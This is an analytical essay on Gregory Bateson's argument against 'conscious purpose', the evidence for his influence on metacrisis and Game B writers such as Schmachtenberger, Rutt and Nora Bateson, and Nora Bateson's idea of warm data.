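# Gregory Bateson's ideas in metacrisis and Game B writing on technology and civilizational risk

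## The writers, their terms and their links to Bateson

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and societies steer themselves by reacting to the results of their own behaviour. In the late 1960s he used the term "conscious purpose" for awareness that notices only what is relevant to getting what one wants next. He argued that it becomes dangerous when combined with modern technology, because it damages the larger systems people depend on.

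Over roughly the past decade, a loose circle of podcast hosts, essayists and founders of small institutes has made similar arguments. They speak of a metacrisis, meaning that many global crises share underlying causes. Some of them hope for "Game B", a social order that would replace the current competitive one ("Game A") and would not destroy itself. Several use the name "Moloch" for competition in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. Gregory Bateson's daughter Nora is a regular guest on their podcasts. Her contributions continue her father's work, but the evidence supports a much weaker link for the others.

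Two terms from outside the circle, feedback and runaway, come up throughout. Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects the process itself. The usual example is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning weights swings outward and partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine, so the weights drop and the valve opens again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the disturbance, and a system with such loops is self-correcting. In positive feedback the response adds to the disturbance, as when two states each buy weapons because the other is buying them. A disturbance that halves on every trip round the loop shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2 and soon stops mattering, while one that doubles grows from 8 to 8,192 in ten trips. Runaway is exponential change like this, and it begins when something cuts or overwhelms the loops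 that had kept a variable in check.

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, for example through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild.

### The people

Gregory Bateson's father, William, was the biologist who named genetics. Gregory did fieldwork in Bali and New Guinea in the 1930s with his wife, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, and later turned to psychiatry and communication. Brockman (2004), in *Gregory Bateson*, credits him with being the first to apply cybernetics to the social sciences and with the double bind theory of schizophrenia, which traced the illness to contradictory messages that a person can neither obey nor escape. In July 1967 he lectured on "consciousness versus nature"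 at a congress in London. Transcripts of the congress survive in the archive of Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation* (1967). The following year he wrote a position paper on conscious purpose for a conference at Burg Wartenstein in Austria. Bateson (1972) reprinted it in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, with essays on anthropology, psychiatry, evolution and the theory of knowledge.

Nora Bateson, his youngest daughter, is a filmmaker and writer who heads the International Bateson Institute in Sweden. She made the documentary *An Ecology of Mind*, which Docuseek describes as a portrait of her father. She also runs group conversations to gather what she calls warm data, information about the relationships that hold a complex system together.

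Daniel Schmachtenberger is the best-known proponent of the idea of the metacrisis. His ideas spread mostly through long video interviews. He and Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who did his doctoral work at Harvard, are founding members of the Consilience Project, which publishes on how societies make sense of things together. Nate Hagens left Wall Street to study energy and economic growth and now hosts the podcast The Great Simplification. In 2024 he brought Schmachtenberger and Nora Bateson together on the podcast for a round table, *The Ecology of Communication*. The other guests were Rex Weyler, a co-founder of Greenpeace International, and Vanessa Andreotti, a dean at the University of Victoria in Canada.

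Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster and three-time British champion, co-founded and directs the organisation Perspectiva. In his essay *Tasting the Pickle* (2021), he tries to describe the human predicament without relying too heavily on the word metacrisis. Jim Rutt retired from business in 2001, took up complexity science at the Santa Fe Institute, and hosts a podcast that regularly covers Game B. His close friend Jordan Hall is another of the main voices on Game B. Rutt says Hall is concerned with turning grand theories from complexity science into a way of living.

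### The word "metacrisis"

The idea of a metacrisis predates the word. In a founding document from 1970, the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the future of industrial civilisation, argued that dividing reality into separate, well-bounded problems creates a further problem that the usual concepts cannot solve. The Club called this a "problematique" or "meta-system of problems". The quotation comes from *Metacrisis*, an overview of the term's history on the site The Wider Angle. Its author searched academic databases and found only a handful of uses of "metacrisis" before 2010, all of them narrow, including one that referred to political stalemate in the Middle East.

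David Lane and van der Leeuw seem to have been the first to use "metacrisis" in its present broad sense, in the 2011 paper *Innovation, Sustainability and ICT*. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises share an origin in a "social meta-crisis" caused by the way society organises innovation. In their view, governments and firms treat growth through innovation as a primary goal, and this leads to the separate crises.

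The word then appeared in two largely separate academic settings. *Metatheory for the Twenty-First Century* (2015) came out of conferences between followers of Ken Wilber's integral theory and of Roy Bhaskar's critical realism, two philosophies that insist on studying any subject at several levels at once. Its editors chose "metacrisis" because they wanted a word that covered both interlocking political, economic and ecological troubles and the beliefs, worldviews and spiritual lives through which people understand and respond to them. The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst diagnosed a "meta-crisis of liberalism" in *The Politics of Virtue* (2016). They argued that liberal thought had first redefined human beings as detached individuals, and that liberal practice had then replaced mutual recognition with wealth, power and pleasure. They counted economic instability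 and ecological damage among the results.

Stein had contributed a chapter to the metatheory volume, and he brought the word "metacrisis" to a wider readership. In *Education in a Time Between Worlds* and the later article *Education is the Metacrisis* (2022), he describes four interwoven crises of meaning, sense-making, capability and legitimacy. He sees all four as concerning education in the broad sense of passing a culture from one generation to the next, and he thinks the most pressing problems are in people's minds and souls.

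Schmachtenberger took the term from this milieu and changed its emphasis. As *Metacrisis* reconstructs it, he combined the integral theorists' word with an argument about incentives that he probably took from Scott Alexander, a blogger whose *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularised the phrase "multipolar trap" for the kind of competition described above. Schmachtenberger calls the underlying dynamics that produce many different risks "generator functions", and he stresses the structural ones: markets that reward harm, and rivalries that no participant can safely leave. He grants that culture and psychology matter, but doubts that improving them will achieve much while the incentives stay as they are.

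Writers now use "metacrisis" for two diagnoses, so a reader has to check which is meant. In *Jonathan Rowson on Our Metacrisis Pickle*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Rowson said that there is no such thing as *the* metacrisis and that he had listed ten kinds to show how ridiculous it is to pin the idea to one. Pressed for a short version, he described it as a crisis of perception and understanding that lies within the other crises.

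Polycrisis, a related term, means several crises that interact and make one another worse. For example, a drought raises food prices, high prices bring down a government, and the new government stops repairing the dams. These crises need no common cause. Calling the same events part of a metacrisis adds the claim that something underneath produces troubles of this sort, so that dealing with them one at a time will fail. This claim is clear in Schmachtenberger's version, which implies that weakening a generator function should reduce many risks together. It is less clear in the work of Nicholas Hedlund, one of the editors of the 2015 volume, who finds causes in psychology, culture, biology and society at once. *Metacrisis* raises the objection that this looks like an ordinary polycrisis with more kinds of crisis in it. Hedlund answers that accounts of polycrisis leave out the inner dimensions.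 That is a reason for a fuller list of causes, but it does not show that the causes are shared, which was the reason for having a separate word.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Bateson lectures in London on "consciousness versus nature" |
| 1968 | Burg Wartenstein conference on conscious purpose |
| 1970 | The Club of Rome describes a "meta-system of problems" |
| 1972 | Bateson publishes *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* |
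| 1980 | Bateson dies |
| 2011 | Lane and van der Leeuw write of a "social meta-crisis" |
| 2014 | Alexander publishes *Meditations on Moloch* |
| 2015 | The metatheory volume adopts "metacrisis" |
| 2016 | Milbank and Pabst publish *The Politics of Virtue* |
| 2019 | Nora Bateson and Rutt record their first podcast conversation |
| 2020 | Schmachtenberger speaks of Moloch in an early video |
| 2021 | Rowson publishes *Tasting the Pickle* |
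| 2024 | Schmachtenberger and Nora Bateson join Hagens's round table |

### How much leads back to Bateson

Gregory Bateson died three decades before Lane and van der Leeuw wrote their paper, and the overview of the word's history mentions neither him nor his daughter Nora. If he influenced these writers, it was through his books, people who knew him, or Nora. Most of the circle's output is spoken and seldom cites sources, so the remaining evidence is whom the speakers name when they explain where an idea came from.

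Nora Bateson traces two of her terms to her father. She told Hagens on The Great Simplification that "warm data" comes from his phrase "warm ideas", by which he meant ideas not isolated from the relationships around them. "Transcontextual", her word for what shows up only across several contexts at once, such as family, economy and health, comes from his *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Nora Bateson on Complexity & the Transcontextual* (2019), she said that the word jumped off the page at her and that her institute's purpose is to continue her father's and grandfather's work.

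However, Nora Bateson learned from her father directly only as a child. She gave her age as 51 in that conversation, so she was eleven or twelve when he died. She speaks of having grown up with complexity "in my breakfast cereal" and of learning at home to notice it in daily life. She must have learned the technical vocabulary largely from reading and from making the film. Some ideas in her work are also not her father's. He used the term schismogenesis for patterns of interaction that drive people apart, and he described two forms. In the complementary form, one side grows more dominant as the other grows more submissive. In the symmetrical form, two equals compete until nothing but the competition remains. Nora Bateson adds "systems holdback", in which each person gives less because the other is giving less. She told Hagens that a Finnish group, not her father, had developed it. This is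 the part of her teaching that most resembles a multipolar trap, and she was still describing the same logic in The Great Simplification's *Why Community Fails* (2026).

For Schmachtenberger, the evidence is instead his recorded acquaintance with Bateson's daughter, Nora. In the 2024 round table, published as a transcript by The Great Simplification, he mentioned their earlier public dialogues and said, "I learned so much from her." He did not say what he had learned. He was talking about style, and said that some of her followers found his long academic words almost military, while some of his followers heard only poetry in hers. He took up her remarks several times, including her advice to begin a polarised discussion somewhere other than the point of dispute. This is good evidence that he listens to her but poor evidence that his account of existential risk came from her father, particularly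 since he was already speaking of Moloch in public by 2020.

In the same transcript, Schmachtenberger freely credits other people. About twenty-six minutes in, Andreotti quotes an Indigenous leader, Chief Ninawa, who traces colonialism to a false sense that humans are separable from the land. Schmachtenberger answers that David Bohm and Jiddu Krishnamurti said exactly this. Bohm was a physicist who held that thought breaks an undivided world into fragments, and Krishnamurti was an Indian philosopher with whom he held long dialogues. Schmachtenberger adds that people who believe things are separable will think they can benefit one thing at the expense of another that it depends on. Later he cites Lao Tzu and the logician Charles Sanders Peirce on the limits of words, St Francis on listening and the Buddha on desire. He never names Gregory Bateson, although the point about separability is the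 one closest to Bateson's own and the other three guests all refer to Bateson. Weyler says he learned from Nora Bateson and her father to ask how natural systems change, and that the answer is by learning. Andreotti recalls something "your dad talked about", and Nora Bateson uses her father's word for escalating conflict.

The reference lists for a conversation recorded in January 2023 give a similar picture, and neither includes Bateson. The list for the first half, in Deep Transformation's *Developing a Deeper Understanding of Life*, includes Bohm, Krishnamurti, the inventor Buckminster Fuller, the physicist and systems writer Fritjof Capra, and Stein. Deep Transformation's list for the second half adds Marshall McLuhan, who studied how media shape culture, and Marvin Harris, an anthropologist who divided a civilisation into infrastructure, social structure and superstructure, roughly its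 means of production, its institutions and its beliefs. The claim that tools change the minds and values of the people who use them might look Batesonian, but it could also come from Harris and McLuhan. The lists also link to a Consilience Project article on technology and values that surveys both men's work.

This evidence doesn't rule out Bateson's influence on Schmachtenberger. A podcast's staff compiled the lists, and the two occasions are a small part of the hours he has recorded. His parents taught him systems theory as part of his homeschooling, so he could have absorbed Bateson's ideas early without knowing they were Bateson's. The ideas may also have reached him through Capra, who knew Bateson and wrote about him. But almost anyone can be connected to Bateson through enough intermediaries. For example, Schmachtenberger spent his eleventh birthday at Greenpeace's headquarters and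 says that early exposure to its work helped set his course, and Weyler, who co-founded Greenpeace International, credits Bateson. Schmachtenberger and Weyler, however, first met on that call in 2024.

By December 2019 Game B had been going long enough for Rutt to speak of its "original" period, but he was only then learning Nora Bateson's terms. He read her book *Small Arcs of Larger Circles* and watched her film to prepare for their conversation that month. According to the transcript from The Jim Rutt Show, he told her that he had discovered the word "transcontextual" five days earlier and had only just come across warm data. She said that she was amused by Game B and trying to work out what it was. Rutt admired Gregory Bateson as one of the great polymaths of the twentieth century, but he presented the Santa Fe Institute's complexity science as his own way into these questions. Any borrowing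 from the Batesons that shows in these recordings came afterwards and is small. In the 2022 episode *Nora Bateson on a Return to Earnestness*, for example, he liked her use of the word "morale" so much that he said he would use it and credit her, and he soon applied it to the communities that Game B people hope to build.

Hagens falls somewhere in between. He told Nora Bateson that he had several of her father's books, but he had to ask her what schismogenesis was and whether her father had invented the term. When she explained the complementary form, he immediately translated it into a positive feedback loop, which suggests he was fitting Bateson into a framework he already had. Rowson told Rutt that the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist was one of his biggest influences of the past decade. McGilchrist contrasts a narrow, grasping form of attention with a broad, watchful one, a distinction similar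 to Bateson's.

The remaining evidence is the many similarities in argument. Schmachtenberger told Hagens in The Great Simplification (2024) that progress requires caution and restraint, and that the best way to solve a problem is very often to remove something instead of creating something new. *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, a paper on Bateson's 1968 conference, describes Bateson's deep discomfort with the popular remedies for the ills he saw, and his wish to put the urge to fix things at once into "a kind of Taoist double bind". But Schmachtenberger quotes the *Tao Te Ching* himself, and distrust of piecemeal solutions was common among systems thinkers by 1970, as the Club of Rome's document shows. Because the two men could have drawn on the same older books, their agreement is weak evidence that Schmachtenberger read Bateson. A distinctive term would be better evidence. "Schismogenesis"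 and "transcontextual" appear in these conversations when Nora Bateson takes part, while Schmachtenberger's "multipolar trap" can be traced to Alexander and his "attractors" to complexity science.

The likeness is also limited, because Bateson blamed a way of perceiving, which technology then makes powerful. He is therefore closer to Stein, and to Rowson's crisis of perception, than to Schmachtenberger, who thinks people may be unable to stop even when they see the danger clearly.

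Alexander took the name Moloch from "Howl", a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who knew Bateson, but this coincidence doesn't show that Bateson influenced the name. Ginsberg published "Howl" in 1956, eleven years before he and Bateson sat on a panel at the same London congress. The panel, which also included the television director Roy Battersby, took place on 19 July 1967, two days after Bateson's lecture. The archive entry from Villon Films records that Bateson discussed ecology and one of Battersby's films.

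## Bateson's argument about conscious purpose

Bateson argued against conscious purpose in the London lecture "Conscious Purpose versus Nature" and again in "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation", a position paper for Burg Wartenstein. *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* reprints both. The congress archive at Villon Films dates the lecture transcript 17 July 1967. A footnote in *Steps* dates the lecture August 1968, which would place it after the paper, but the archive's date is more credible because the congress took place in 1967. The paper is therefore the later version, and it is drier and more exact than the lecture.

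In S-USIH's *Bateson's Great Refusal* (2018), a review of Anthony Chaney's book on Bateson, the historian Lilian Calles Barger distinguishes two camps at the London congress. One wanted a revolution in political and social institutions, the other to change the psyche, with or without drugs. Barger argues that Bateson disagreed with both because they overlooked how far people depend on the surroundings they hope to change. Bateson opened his talk by comparing the quarrels of the day to the conflict between imperial Rome and its subjects in Palestine. He said the downtrodden usually hope to become imperialists themselves, so a victory for either side leaves in place the pattern he wanted to explain.

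### Self-correcting systems

Bateson took his central image from Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin. In an essay he sent to Darwin from Indonesia, Wallace compared natural selection to the governor of a steam engine, which checks the engine's irregularities, because a serious defect makes an animal's life difficult from the start and so cannot spread far. Bateson called this the first cybernetic model. A governor keeps a flywheel's speed constant by changing the fuel supply, and Bateson generalised from this that every self-correcting system keeps something constant by letting something else vary.

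He then described three such systems, each inside the next. A person keeps a steady temperature and blood chemistry, and a fairly steady set of opinions. He said people deflect facts that would disturb them, so they can fail to see the obvious. The person lives in a society, which has its own ways of staying stable, and the society exists within an ecosystem.

All three contain parts that would grow without limit if nothing stopped them, which is easiest to see in the ecosystem. A species that cannot produce more young than there were parents will die out, so every surviving species can grow exponentially. An English oak wood may hold a thousand species, and it remains the same sort of wood only because they compete with and depend on one another in ways that keep each in check. If someone kills off the thrushes, other populations will grow exponentially until something else stops them, and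 the new limit may be much worse than the old one. When hunger finally halts a population, the survivors are half starved and have overgrazed their food, usually past the point of recovery. Bateson thought that groups in a society and organs in a body compete with and depend on one another in the same uneasy way.

### What reaches consciousness

Bateson used "mind" to mean much more than awareness. Lowney (2021), in *Beautiful Minds*, explains this with Bateson's example of someone chopping down a tree. Each stroke of the axe gives information that adjusts the next, so the self-correcting loop includes the axe and the tree as well as the person. Most of the information that travels around such loops never becomes conscious.

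Bateson argued that not everything in the mind could become conscious. He compared the mind to a television set, whose screen cannot display everything that happens inside the set because showing the work of one more component would take extra circuits, and showing the work of those circuits would take still more. In the same way, a part of the mind cannot report on the whole. He also claimed that each added report lowers the share of events that reach the screen, but this does not follow. Suppose the screen shows 100 of the 1,000 events in the set, or 10%. Showing 10 more events lowers the share to about 9% if the extra circuits create 200 new events, but raises it to nearly 11% if they create only 20. The rest of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that consciousness is selective.

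Bateson said that our purposes determine much of what we notice. As he lectured, he noticed who was listening because he wanted people to hear him, but he was aware of very little else that reached his eyes. He described consciousness as a "short-cut device" for getting what one wants next, such as dinner, a Beethoven sonata, sex or, above all, money or power.

In the 1968 paper, Bateson described purposeful reasoning as a line: D is desirable, B leads to C, and C leads to D, so the way to get D is to do B. But bodies, societies and ecosystems mostly run in loops, in which D goes on to affect B and much else. A person who reasons in lines sees only what Bateson called "arcs of circuits" and misses how the arcs connect. His main conclusion was that if conscious thought influences action and depends on a sample skewed by purpose, then people's picture of themselves and the world must differ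 systematically from the truth, and this must distort how they adapt. Systematic mistakes can add up over many decisions, whereas random ones would partly cancel out.

His chief example was medicine. Doctors decide to get rid of polio, and they devote money and effort to it until Jonas Salk and others find a vaccine. Then they move on to cancer. After many such successes, medicine is a "bag of tricks", some of them very valuable, with little knowledge of the body as a self-correcting whole. The physiologist Walter Cannon had written a book called *The Wisdom of the Body*. Bateson remarked that nobody had written one on the wisdom of medical science, because wisdom is what it lacks. He defined wisdom as knowledge of the larger interactive system, which is likely to produce exponential change if disturbed, and later in the lecture he added that a wise person also lets this knowledge guide action.

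### Technology and the garden

Bateson argued that modern technology had made conscious purpose a reason to worry, even though people had lived by it for at least a million years. Aircraft, weapons, pesticides and medicine let people pursue the same narrow purposes with enough force to upset the balance of a body, a society or an ecosystem.

He then retold the story as a parable. Two clever apes, Adam and Eve, live in a fertile garden where one fruit hangs out of reach. Adam stacks one box on another and gets the apple. Overconfident after this success, they begin to do everything by plan. By doing this, they throw God out of the garden. "God" is Bateson's name for the way the whole garden, including the apes, works together. Soon the topsoil disappears, some plants become weeds and some animals become pests. Adam, who now has to work much harder for his food, decides that God is vengeful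 and that he should never have eaten the apple.

Bateson called both of Adam's conclusions nonsense, because Adam still does not see himself as part of the system that has gone wrong. He expected President Lyndon Johnson to reason the same way about Vietnam, feeling that he had pursued sensible aims and blaming the mess on the wickedness of others or his own sin. Such messes also tend to get worse, because people in an emergency plan less far ahead and reach for another quick remedy. Bateson conceded that a parable is not data about human behaviour. His parable also leaves out the possibility that Adam could get his apple without losing the topsoil.

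### How a disturbance spreads

"Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation" also describes how a self-correcting system responds to a disturbance. To hold one variable, V1, at its usual value, the system changes V2 and V3. If other loops are holding V2 and V3 steady too, V4 and V5 have to change, and the change spreads outward. Over time the system comes to depend on the original disturbance, as an addict's body does on a drug.

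Bateson's social example was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. The ban threatened the supply of drink, and American society reacted to maintain it. Bootlegging appeared as a new profession, and the police changed to deal with it. Bateson's theory led him to expect that when people proposed repealing the ban, the bootleggers, and possibly some of the police, would want to keep it, but he gave no evidence that this happened. Americans drank less, at least in the early years, so society restored only part of the supply.

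Bateson used the example of a diver to explain warning signals. The urge to breathe comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, which is fairly harmless, rather than a lack of oxygen, which can kill, so the body reacts while there is still time. A diver who learns to ignore the carbon dioxide signal can stay down longer, but may run out of oxygen without further warning. Bateson concluded that, in general, the variable that triggers a correction should not itself be harmful. Starvation breaks this rule as a check on population, because by the time it acts it has already damaged both the animals and their food supply. The rule is one of the most practical ideas in the paper, since a person examining any system can check whether a signal comes before the damage and whether someone is still responding to it.

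Bateson gave no figures for how runaway begins, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a deviation from normal, such as an excess of pests in a field, would grow by 10% a year if left alone, but predators remove 15% a year, with both percentages based on the amount at the start of the year. The excess then shrinks by 5% a year, from 100 to about 49 after fourteen years. If a farmer's spraying kills most of the predators, so that they remove only 5%, the excess grows by 5% a year. It doubles in about fourteen years and passes 1,100 in fifty. The pests breed no faster than before, so a farmer who studies only the pests won't find the cause, which is that spraying weakened the correcting loop. Growth can also overwhelm a loop that is still intact. The excess would grow at the same 5% a year if predators still removed 15% but something raised the pests' own growth to 20%.

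Exponential growth of this kind always stops somewhere, as Bateson noted. Another check may take hold, or the system may break down.

### Why the danger has grown

Bateson gives three reasons in the paper why an old habit of mind had become an urgent problem. One is that people change their surroundings instead of changing themselves. They clear land for cities, then create single-species environments for the plants and animals they live on, such as fields of corn and sheds of hens. Bateson thought that ecosystems tend to become simplified in this way wherever an organism controls its environment. His examples included conifer forests and colonies of fungi, so he did not think an organism needed consciousness to crowd out other life.

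Another reason is the "power ratio" between conscious purpose and the environment, which Bateson said had changed rapidly over the previous hundred years. In *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, Phillip Guddemi builds on this remark to explain why power makes people less responsive. He defines power as a relationship in which one party has to adapt more than the other. As people gain power over their surroundings, less of what happens there forces them to react. A village that eats only what one valley grows will notice when the soil fails, but shoppers whose food comes from many countries can buy from somewhere else and may never learn of the failure. Guddemi suggests that some traditional societies may have lived in better balance with their environments because they had less power over them, not because they thought more wisely. If he is right, part of the blindness comes from distance and wealth,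 and changing how people think would not remove it.

Bateson's last reason was that many "self-maximizing entities", as he called them, had appeared over the previous century. They included companies, trusts, political parties, unions and nations, and many had a legal status something like that of a person. He argued that they consist of parts of persons, and are neither persons nor groups of whole persons. When Mr Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the purposes of the company, or even just of the department he represents. He is supposed to set aside his love of a particular river or his worry about his grandchildren. Ideally, he would act on conscious purpose alone, with nothing to correct it. Bateson wrote that, mercifully, Mr Smith never quite manages this, and wider considerations influence some decisions.

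Guddemi finds a legal counterpart in fiduciary duty, the obligation to put the interests of the person one acts for ahead of one's own. Companies have used it to justify doing no more for the environment than regulations require, arguing that directors must maximise profit for shareholders. He adds that subordinates in a hierarchy adapt to their superiors' aims, so the organisation loses the benefit of their independent judgment, even though they may be the first to notice problems outside it.

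This passage complicates the view that Bateson criticized only how people perceive the world. Mr Smith may already know that the factory is poisoning the river, but his role keeps him from acting on that knowledge, so teaching him ecology would not help much. Here Bateson comes close to the later writers who blame incentives, but he did not go on to ask what would happen to a company that let Mr Smith think with his whole mind if its rivals did not do the same.

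### Three root causes

In March 1970 Bateson testified before a committee of the Hawaii State Senate on behalf of a University of Hawaii committee. The senators were considering a bill to create a state office and a university centre for environmental problems. In his testimony, "The Roots of Ecological Crisis", he used the insecticide DDT to explain why they should look beyond individual pollutants.

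DDT was itself a quick remedy. After its discovery as an insecticide in 1939, people used it to protect crops and prevent deaths from malaria, especially among soldiers overseas. Scientists knew by 1950 that it was seriously toxic to many other animals. By then manufacturers had invested heavily in it, the target insects were becoming immune, and the animals that normally ate those insects were dying. The population had also grown, partly because DDT had saved lives, so more people needed the crops. Bateson said the world had become addicted to DDT and was only beginning to control the danger in 1970. The sequence follows his 1968 account of a spreading disturbance almost step by step.

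Bateson traced all the current threats to human survival to three causes: technological progress, population growth, and certain errors in Western thinking. (Schmachtenberger's much later list of causes is similar.) The errors included the beliefs that people are at war with their environment and with one another, that they can have unilateral control over nature, that the frontier will expand forever, and that technology will solve everything. Each cause reinforces itself. More people have more children, inventions lead to further inventions, and people who believe in their power over nature find that belief confirmed, at least for a while. Each also reinforces the other two. Population growth spurs invention and makes people anxious enough to treat nature as an enemy, while technology allows the population to grow and makes people more arrogant.

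Bateson found this hopeful. He said all three causes were necessary for the destruction of the world, so correcting any one of them would prevent it. He thought nobody could stop technological progress, though governments might steer it, and he had no solution for population. He therefore saw attitudes as the only place to begin.

Bateson's conclusion does not fit well with the loops he had just described. If each pair of causes is self-promoting, population and technology would keep driving each other upward even after a complete change of attitudes. Bateson could reply that people with better attitudes would have fewer children and choose less harmful technology. They might, but his argument would then depend on how strongly attitudes affect population and technology compared with how strongly those two affect each other, and he estimates neither in his testimony.

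### Missing feedback and doing harm

Bateson's argument shows that people who attend only to what they want can miss feedback, but not that missing it must do harm. Self-correcting systems absorb most disturbances, which is why they last. In the illustration above, a farmer whose spraying reduced the predators' share from 15% to 12% would be just as ignorant of the loop, but the pests would still decline, by 2% a year instead of 5%. For harm to occur, the disturbance must be large enough to turn that decline into growth, and people must learn of the change too late to reverse it. Bateson's point about technology is a reason to think large disturbances are more likely, but it does not identify which actions will be too large.

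Vaccination is the hard case for Bateson's argument, because the polio vaccine achieved a very narrow purpose, getting rid of one disease, and did enormous good. In his lecture, Bateson does not claim that the vaccine did any harm, and he calls the discovery of such tricks an extraordinary achievement. He objects to the kind of science that such narrow purposes produce. Some admirers go further. Naked Punch's *Against the Tyranny of Fragmentation* lists vaccines alongside dams, pesticides and wars as technological "fixes" that upset ecological balances, and presents this as Bateson's view.

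His other writings give that reading some support. In a 1969 talk to mental health professionals in Hawaii, he said that a "fantastic compulsion to save individual lives" had created the possibility of world famine in the immediate future. This is a specific claim about a missing loop in which medicine lowers the death rate, population grows, and hunger follows. The world's population has more than doubled since then without a worldwide famine. Farmers raised their yields, and people in most countries began to have fewer children, which many demographers attribute partly to better child survival. If they are right, saving lives also strengthened a check on population growth, and Bateson left that loop out of his account.

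Vaccines also work with self-correcting systems. A vaccine prepares the immune system to respond to an infection without anyone's conscious help. At the level of a society, an epidemic is itself a runaway, and vaccination supplies the missing governor. If each patient infects two others, cases double with every round, but once more than half the population is immune, each patient infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies away. The people who developed vaccination wanted one thing and looked for the shortest way to get it, just as the users of DDT did. DDT did much more damage because of biological details, such as how quickly insects evolve resistance and whether a poison builds up in the animals that eat them, not because its users had a narrower purpose.

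People learned those details through deliberate research, which showed that DDT was harming birds. Rachel Carson told the public in *Silent Spring* in 1962. In his testimony, Bateson called it "reasonably certain" that all fish-eating birds were doomed. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and ospreys, brown pelicans and bald eagles recovered. The correction came decades late, which supports his charge that purposeful people overlook feedback. But the people who brought it about were also pursuing a purpose, and his account does little to explain how such people notice feedback loops that others miss.

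Bateson also assumed that undisturbed nature is in balance, an idea that most ecologists have given up. According to Simberloff (2014), in *The “Balance of Nature”*, they regard the phrase as useless for explanation because it has meant so many different things. Wallace, from whom Bateson took the idea of the governor, asked in a notebook around 1855, "Where is the balance?", when locusts can devastate whole regions. In the experiments in *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations*, two types of the bacterium *E. coli* and an intermittent food supply were enough to produce chaos, meaning irregular swings that are very hard to predict. Leite, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation in ecological systems*, searched the ecological literature for any proposal that one part of an ecosystem specialises in regulating the rest, and found none. They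 also note that V. C. Wynne-Edwards, whom Bateson cites on the limits to animal populations, was criticised for his idea that populations regulate their own size. They do find feedback and a degree of stability in ecosystems, however, and stability at one level can coexist with disorder at another. In a mathematical model by Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024), in *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, each species swings unpredictably between rarity and abundance while the overall proportion of rare to common species stays the same. Bateson's argument can hold without a permanent balance, provided that there are checks on growth which people can weaken without noticing, and the history of DDT shows that such checks exist.

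Guddemi defends Bateson by advising readers to interpret "homeostasis", the self-regulation that keeps a body alive, loosely, because ecosystems and societies lack the clear boundaries of an organism. The stricter reading has also attracted political criticism, since rulers have long justified hierarchy by comparing society to a body with a head. Guddemi then compares Bateson with the ecologist C. S. Holling, who with his colleagues sorted common beliefs about nature into types. In one, nature returns to balance after a disturbance. In another, it has several stable states, and in a third, a small disturbance can set off a cascade of further damage. Guddemi finds something of all three in Bateson, and the texts support him, since Bateson wrote of steady states, new stopping places and damage that nobody can undo. But a theory that allows for recovery, a new stable state or collapse is compatible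 with almost any result of an intervention. Giving advice about a particular system requires finding out which outcome is likely, and that takes measurements that Bateson's essays do not supply.

Guddemi also thinks that neuroscience has confirmed Bateson's view of consciousness. He cites the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compares conscious attention to a spotlight that picks out a little of what is happening in the theatre of the mind. This supports the claim that consciousness is selective, but the functions of consciousness that Guddemi takes from Baars include detecting errors, learning, and helping information flow between parts of the mind. If Baars is right, consciousness does some of the correcting that Bateson hoped to get from elsewhere, chiefly love, art, religion and contact with nature.

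Barger thinks Bateson's view leaves a problem about human agency, because if every deliberate solution comes from the same habit of mind as the trouble, people who accept the diagnosis may feel unable to decide on anything. Bateson did not draw that conclusion himself. He testified in Hawaii for a stated purpose, in support of a particular bill that later passed. He wanted the new offices to diagnose the wider causes of environmental damage and suggest remedies where they could.

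## Warm data: what it is and how it is gathered

Gregory Bateson left little guidance on how to notice in time the loops that purposeful action disturbs. His daughter Nora took up that problem, and in 2012 coined the term "warm data" for the information she thought people were missing. The International Bateson Institute's *Warm Data* defines it as relational and transcontextual information about "the interrelationships that integrate elements of a complex system". An earlier version of *Warm Data* contrasts warm data with "cold data", meaning quantities, and warns that statistics alone can lead to actions that do not suit a complex situation.

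An invented school of 600 pupils, 60 of whom miss more than one day in ten, illustrates the contrast. The head teacher can tell from the register who is away, on which days, and whether absence is rising. The usual response is to write to the parents and then fine them. One of the 60 is a fourteen-year-old girl whose mother has started a job with an early shift. The girl now takes her little brother to his primary school, which opens at the same time as hers, so she arrives late and gets a detention. She has noticed that nobody gives her a detention for missing the whole day, so on bad mornings she stays at home. Her mother, afraid of a fine, has stopped answering the school's calls.

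These facts come from employment, family life, school rules and the law, and no single office holds them all. Together they show that the penalty for lateness is causing some of the absence. A head who knew this might drop the detention or ask the primary school to open fifteen minutes earlier. The head would still need the figures, because the girl's story doesn't show whether two or forty of the absent pupils are in her position, and the register is the best way to check a term later whether the change worked.

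Nora Bateson at least sometimes accepts this division of labour. She says on the institute's site that warm data is not meant to replace or diminish other data, and in GDI's *why warm data is the key to understanding complexity* she describes the two kinds as complementary. Data Smart Schools' *Warm Data (Nora Bateson)* (2020), written by researchers who study how schools use data, adopts the idea in this sense. The researchers take from her the habit of asking what the warm data is on any statistic.

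This version is hard to disagree with but not very new, since social researchers have long added interviews and fieldwork to their numbers. Other accounts make stronger claims. Race for Water's *The Warm Data booklet*, which credits Nora Bateson and the facilitator Matthew Schutte, says that warm data cannot be measured or produce repeatable results and is not objective. Jeff Bloom, an adviser to the institute, separates warm data even from qualitative research, whose results he calls cool or lukewarm in *A Brief Look at Warm Data* (2017).

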